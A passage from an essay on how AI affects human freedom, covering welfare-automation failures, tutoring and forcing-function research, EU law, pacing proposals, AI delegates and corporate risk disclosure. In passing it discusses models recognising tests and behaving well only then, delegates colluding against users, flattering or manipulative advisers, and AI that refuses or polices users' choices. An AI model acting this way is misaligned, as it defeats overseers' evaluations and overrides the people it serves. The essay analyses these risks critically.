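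O'Sullivan partly allows for this reply. He grants that abstract work on superintelligence has clarified questions about control, and he suggests international limits on the most dangerous research. He also says his case for democratic control doesn't depend on whether superintelligence arrives. If it did, somebody would still have chosen to build it, and the public could still ask who gave them the right. Legislators have limited time to divide between the two worries, but both are often about the same companies.

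### Comparing the cases

The cases differ both in how capable the machine was and in whether the people affected could contest what it did:

| Case | Capability of the machine | Contestability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess and Go programs | Far above any human, at one game | Players can ignore the program, which decides nothing about them | People still play, and Go players have improved |
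| Robodebt | Simple arithmetic | Low in practice for more than four years | Unlawful debts for more than 400,000 people |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Modest, used to choose whom to suspect | Low in practice, because courts failed to protect people | Tens of thousands of parents wrongly accused |
| Claude Mythos 5 | High | The maintainer could refuse the code but had no say in the test | No real-world harm found |

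In these four cases, contestability predicts the harm much better than capability does. But the cases are well known rather than randomly chosen, and they differ in many other ways. For example, a board game and a welfare system would affect people differently whatever software they used. The cases therefore can't show how common such harms are or how much each factor contributes.

These cases can refute sweeping claims, because one counterexample is enough. Chess and Go show that a machine can far surpass people at something they care about without making them less free. Robodebt shows that people can lose a great deal of freedom to a system with almost no intelligence. But the cases don't show that capability is harmless when nobody can check it, because none involves a very capable system whose decisions are very hard to contest. Sparrow and Rost fear that combination.

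Decisions made by more capable systems may also be harder to contest. Robodebt's mistake was simple enough for community groups, lawyers and eventually a court to explain, but it still took more than four years to stop the scheme. If a far more capable system had calculated the debts by a method nobody could follow, its victims might not have been able to show that there was a mistake.

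## Safeguards and what is known of their effects

People who call the risks manageable often have different risks in mind. A chatbot that gives hints instead of answers may protect a user's skills, but it doesn't limit the power of the company that runs it. A court that can overrule a welfare agency doesn't help someone who copies every answer a chatbot gives her. Safeguards also differ in whether they would keep working if AI became far more capable than the people checking it.

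### Hints before answers

An assistant that gives hints leaves the practice to people and so protects them from deskilling, as the tutor in Bastani and colleagues' high-school trial mostly did. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of the research, also describes a trial in which 194 physics students tried both an AI tutor and a class, each based on active learning. They learned more from the tutor, and in less time. This shows that careful AI teaching needn't be slow. The trial doesn't show that hints are better than answers, because it didn't include an ordinary chatbot.

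*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) predicts that people who get hints will learn at least as much as people who get answers, but do worse while they are still using the AI. Beginners may also struggle if the AI leaves all the thinking to them. These drawbacks matter less to a student than to someone who has to finish a firm's accounts by Friday. Anthropic and OpenAI already offer learning modes based on giving hints instead of answers, but the paper found no public evaluation, up to mid-2026, of whether any such mode helps people learn.

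Hints also protect only people who put up with them, since users can usually get the full answer by asking for it. *HelpCoach* (2026) describes a tool that encourages people to work out what kind of help they need before they ask for it. Users rated it 6.2 for helping them recognise what they needed to know, compared with 5.4 for a baseline tool, but these ratings don't show that they learned more. One user wanted the tool to "pop up" whenever they copied too much AI-written code without understanding it. This would be a restriction they chose for themselves, as Andrea did when she gave Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard.

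A far more capable AI could be a better tutor, as Go programs have been. But its hints couldn't take people beyond the limits of human ability, so Ruth still couldn't check reasoning that no human could follow. An employer might also not give her time to learn if a machine could do the work.

### Making people think first

Designers can also try to prevent cognitive surrender. A *cognitive forcing function* interrupts people before they accept an AI's answer, for example by making them commit to their own answer first. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists serve a similar purpose.

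Explaining the AI's answer is less intrusive but less reliable. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. An explanation might therefore help Ruth check a sum but not a recommendation to change careers.

Forcing functions have done better in experiments on single decisions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes research in which people relied less on bad suggestions when they had to consider why the AI might be wrong than when they only saw an explanation. But they often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome. A company that competes for satisfied users has little reason to offer such a feature, especially when many people prefer an AI that flatters them.

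*AI Watchdog*, however, reports that three forcing functions did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on 373 people judging whether psychiatric patients might become violent. They were especially ineffective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. These people may most need a safeguard, since they also did worse in Shaw and Nave's research when a chatbot gave wrong answers.

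It would help if people kept the habit of thinking first after the prompts were removed. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) describes such lasting effects as largely untested in earlier work, and *AI Watchdog* reports no known test of forcing functions against manipulation in longer conversations. There is therefore least evidence about situations like Ruth's, in which an adviser influences someone over years.

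As AI improves, thinking before consulting it improves accuracy less, but the habit could still protect Ruth's authenticity. If she writes down what she wants from a job before she asks for a recommendation, she has a record the adviser didn't influence, which she can compare with what she wants five years later. This works however clever the adviser is, as long as it can't alter the record and hasn't already shaped what she writes.

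### Training for users' later judgement

Companies could also change what they reward during training. Rewarding immediate approval encourages flattery and does little to discourage disempowering replies. A company could instead ask users weeks later whether the advice was good, and train the AI on their answers. This is feasible, since Luettgau and colleagues asked people about their conversations after two to three weeks, but it is slower than collecting thumbs-up ratings, and many users wouldn't reply.

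This should discourage an AI from writing messages that users regret as soon as they send them. It would do less about false beliefs, since most of the users who adopted conspiracy theories kept believing them. It could also reward an AI for changing people's values permanently, because those people would then judge its advice by the values it had given them. A more persuasive AI would be better at earning this approval, so the safeguard could weaken as AI became more capable.

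The company could avoid relying on users' opinions by deciding for itself what is in their long-term interests. But that would be paternalistic and would give the company more power over Ruth.

### Legal rights in Europe

The European Union has two laws that address these threats: the AI Act of 2024 and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). In July 2026 the European Union postponed parts of the AI Act, so some of its protections don't yet apply:

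| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ban on manipulative AI | In force since 2 February 2025 |
| Human oversight of high-risk AI | Starts on 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Right to an explanation | Formally in force since 2 August 2026, but of doubtful use until December 2027 |
| GDPR limits on solely automated decisions | In force, but the European Commission has proposed loosening them |

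The ban covers subliminal, manipulative and deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, but only if they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. If Ruth's adviser flattered her into taking a safe and well-paid job, it would bypass her judgement but probably not break this rule. The ban therefore protects people's welfare better than their autonomy. Regulators may find it hard to recognise manipulation by a very capable system, particularly if the system manipulates people by choosing which true facts to mention.

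The oversight duty requires companies to design high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, lending and welfare, so that people can monitor and override them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the delay was partly because technical standards weren't ready. The bodies writing them had missed two deadlines in 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard.

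Older systems remain exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A welfare agency could install a system in 2027 and use it for about three years before the oversight duty applied. A scheme like Robodebt might fall outside the Act, because simple arithmetic probably doesn't count as AI. The GDPR would be more useful there, since it covers automated decisions even when the software is simple.

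*Article 86*, as published by the European Commission, gives people the right to an explanation if they believe that a decision based on a high-risk system has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Whoever made the decision must explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. A manual by Austria's Sozialministerium (2025) gave the starting date as 2 August 2026, and the law firm Steptoe notes that the July amendment leaves unchanged any dates it doesn't specifically address. But the rules that define high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before then.

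A right to an explanation would have helped the Dutch parents, but not enough, because the courts failed them. With a far more capable system, the explanation might also sound plausible but be impossible for anyone to check.

The GDPR generally forbids important decisions made solely by machines, with exceptions such as contractual necessity and explicit consent, according to AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers in Brussels. The Commission wants to permit such decisions under certain conditions instead. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warns that companies could then call automation necessary for a contract even when a person could have made the decision. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed an early draft by national governments that seemed to drop this change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the governments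 had agreed their position on 21 October. They still had to negotiate, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

The right to an explanation and the GDPR's limits on automated decisions would help Ruth little, because they concern decisions that others make about her, and she makes the decision herself when she follows her adviser. She might gain more from the July amendment, which lets the Commission's AI Office inspect some companies, demand access to their systems and fine them. This oversight reduces the impunity that makes a company's power arbitrary. It doesn't depend on Ruth noticing anything, but the inspectors would have to understand what they found.

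### Whether human review changes outcomes

An organisation can avoid the GDPR's limits by having an employee make the final decision, so much depends on whether the employee really changes anything. Experiments give some reason for doubt. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people followed 80% of the chatbot's wrong answers and 93% of its right ones. Reviewers who did the same would correct at most 20 mistakes and overturn 63 correct decisions:

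mistakes after review ≥ 100 − 20 + 63 = 143

At these rates, review could reduce mistakes only if the AI was wrong more than about 26% of the time. Real reviewers may do much better, because they have training and can look at documents the AI didn't have. But checking every decision becomes less useful as AI improves, because reviewers have fewer mistakes to correct and more correct decisions that they might wrongly change.

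A right to appeal can improve decisions even when routine checks make them worse, because people tend to appeal when they think a decision is wrong. If all 100 people with wrong decisions appealed, along with 100 of the other 900, the same reviewers would correct up to 20 mistakes and wrongly overturn only 7 correct decisions. That could leave 87 mistakes instead of 100.

Appeals work only when people can tell that something is wrong, as Robodebt's victims could from their payslips. If a superior AI judged Ruth a poor risk for a loan, she might not be able to tell whether it was wrong, so her appeal might be little better than a random check.

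Human reviewers also matter for reasons other than accuracy, because they can refuse an order and the public can question them afterwards. But they need real control to serve these purposes. *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education* (Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers at a workshop considered oversight necessary but insufficient. One condition they discussed is that people should be responsible only for what they can control. Otherwise an official who approves hundreds of cases a day takes the blame for the machine's mistakes without being able to prevent them.

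Too much human oversight of AI can also reduce agency. Viberg and colleagues point out that it may involve excessive monitoring of the people using the AI. A teacher who must check every piece of AI feedback may also have less time to discuss it with students. Viberg and colleagues suggest that automating some tasks without human oversight could leave people more control over work they care about.

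### Pacing and regulatory capture

All these safeguards become less reliable if AI improves faster than people learn to check it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, who opposes a general pause, proposed laws to slow the most advanced AI companies. The companies would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

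David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation to suit itself, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic could afford tests that might bankrupt a new competitor, and Ruth would depend more on her adviser if it had fewer rivals. But the rules could still work whatever Amodei's motives are, because a government that could stop Anthropic's training would check the company's power.

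Whether safeguards on AI protect freedom depends mostly on their details. If AI companies chose their own evaluators, they would remain largely unchecked. If smaller firms had to pass the same tests as large ones, the market might become less competitive. The government's power to block training would also need limits, or it could be used arbitrarily.

During a 90-day wait, evaluators could discover some dangers, such as a model that attacks other people's computers, but not what years of advice do to people's values or skills. Even a longer wait might not help if a model could recognise tests and behave well during them. Pacing works best while evaluators can still understand what they are testing, so it may allow time for other safeguards but can't replace them.

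### AI that represents citizens

Another approach is to give people more power. *Building Political Superintelligence* proposes that everyone should have an AI delegate for dealing with government. The delegate could follow council meetings, apply for benefits the person had never claimed, comment on planned regulations and track what elected representatives do. The essay cites research by Snyder and Strömberg, which found that where newspapers covered politics more thoroughly, American voters knew more about their politicians and legislators worked harder. Delegates might have a similar effect by making officials easier to watch.

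A delegate could have helped Robodebt's victims by comparing their payslips with the government's figures and drafting an appeal within minutes. Officials would have found hundreds of thousands of well-documented appeals harder to ignore than scattered complaints, but it would still have taken a court or an election to make them stop.

The essay also describes several failures. An AI system that advised on shareholder votes matched professional advisers quite well, but small changes in the wording of a proposal could reverse its recommendation. When researchers gave AI agents repetitive work, the agents more often adopted the persona of "aggrieved Marxists". A delegate whose stated values change as it works can't reliably represent anyone, whether or not these agents had political convictions. In Japan, AI models recommended the Communist Party to left-wing voters, apparently because they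 could read the party's website but few established newspapers.

A more basic problem is that companies control the AI agents they make. If a user told an agent to file a complaint against its maker, the company could change how the agent responded. The essay suggests a duty of loyalty, like the one a trustee owes, and technical means of detecting when an agent disobeys its user. It also considers the principles that AI companies publish for their models, but objects that a company can rewrite them whenever it likes.

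AI delegates could improve as AI does, unlike human reviewers. If a government used a superior AI to calculate debts, a citizen's own AI might find a mistake that she couldn't. But she would have to trust her delegate, whose work she couldn't check either. Delegates from competing companies could check each other, which would give her some protection as long as they didn't share flaws or cooperate against their users.

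### What the largest companies disclose

Safeguards inside companies are hard for outsiders to see. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies to find out which of 24 AI risks they acknowledged. They included the 100 largest companies and a random sample of 100 from the next 900. Among the 100 largest, they found:

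| Risk | Companies that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 6% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 4% |
| Concentration of power | 0% |
| No AI risk at all | 32% |

None of the companies in the random sample acknowledged loss of agency. The researchers therefore estimate that 0.4% of the 1,000 largest companies do, though the true figure could be as high as 3.1%. The four companies that did acknowledge it were all in the information sector, which includes software and telecommunications.

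A company that doesn't report protecting its customers' autonomy may still do so, for example by letting them appeal against automated decisions. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported doing something to reduce AI risks, but they rarely gave enough detail to show which risks they meant. The study also leaves out some of the companies that matter most to individuals, because several leading AI developers weren't listed on a stock exchange when the researchers chose the sample. Companies are also unlikely to tell investors that their own power endangers the public, even if it does.

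Saeri and colleagues want companies to report on a standard set of risks. They note that when the United Kingdom required listed companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to European peers. That is encouraging, but lost autonomy, unlike emissions, has no agreed unit of measurement. Companies could at least report things that outsiders can count, such as how many automated decisions people challenge and how often the challenges succeed. Those figures would remain useful even if the systems became too complex to understand, provided that people could still recognise bad decisions.

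### When the safeguard does the policing

Some safeguards aim to make the AI itself good. The Cambridge philosophers Huw Price and Karina Vold argue that a powerful AI that merely shared human values could do great harm, because people often treat each other badly. To be safe, it would have to be morally better than people. But such an AI might also discourage conduct that people now take for granted, such as favouring their own group over strangers. Price and Vold call this the "destination" problem, and ask whether people want to live in a "well-curated moral zoo" with fences so good that nobody notices them.

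Price and Vold admit that losing the freedom to behave badly can be progress. Few people regret that they can't keep slaves or smoke in restaurants. But voters can have such bans repealed, whereas they might be unable to overrule an AI that policed their choices. People also disagree about what is wrong, such as whether recommending a nephew for a job is unfair or loyal.

In their example from health care, senior doctors would lose some of their discretion if an AI allocated treatment more fairly than people do. But that discretion is also power over patients, who can seldom challenge it. An AI that followed publicly agreed rules might make patients freer, as long as they could contest its decisions and the public could change the rules.

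An AI that refuses to help people restricts them less than one that actively prevents them from acting. If Ruth's AI adviser won't write the recommendation for her nephew, she can still write it herself, but an adviser that deletes what she wrote is policing her. A rule that AI should refuse but not interfere would keep much of the safety while preserving more freedom, though it wouldn't stop people from doing harm by themselves.

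That distinction depends on people being able to act without AI. If Ruth had forgotten how to write a persuasive letter, or if employers accepted applications only through AI systems with the same standards, a refusal would stop her almost as effectively as a ban. The more people rely on AI, the more power its makers have by deciding what it refuses to do.
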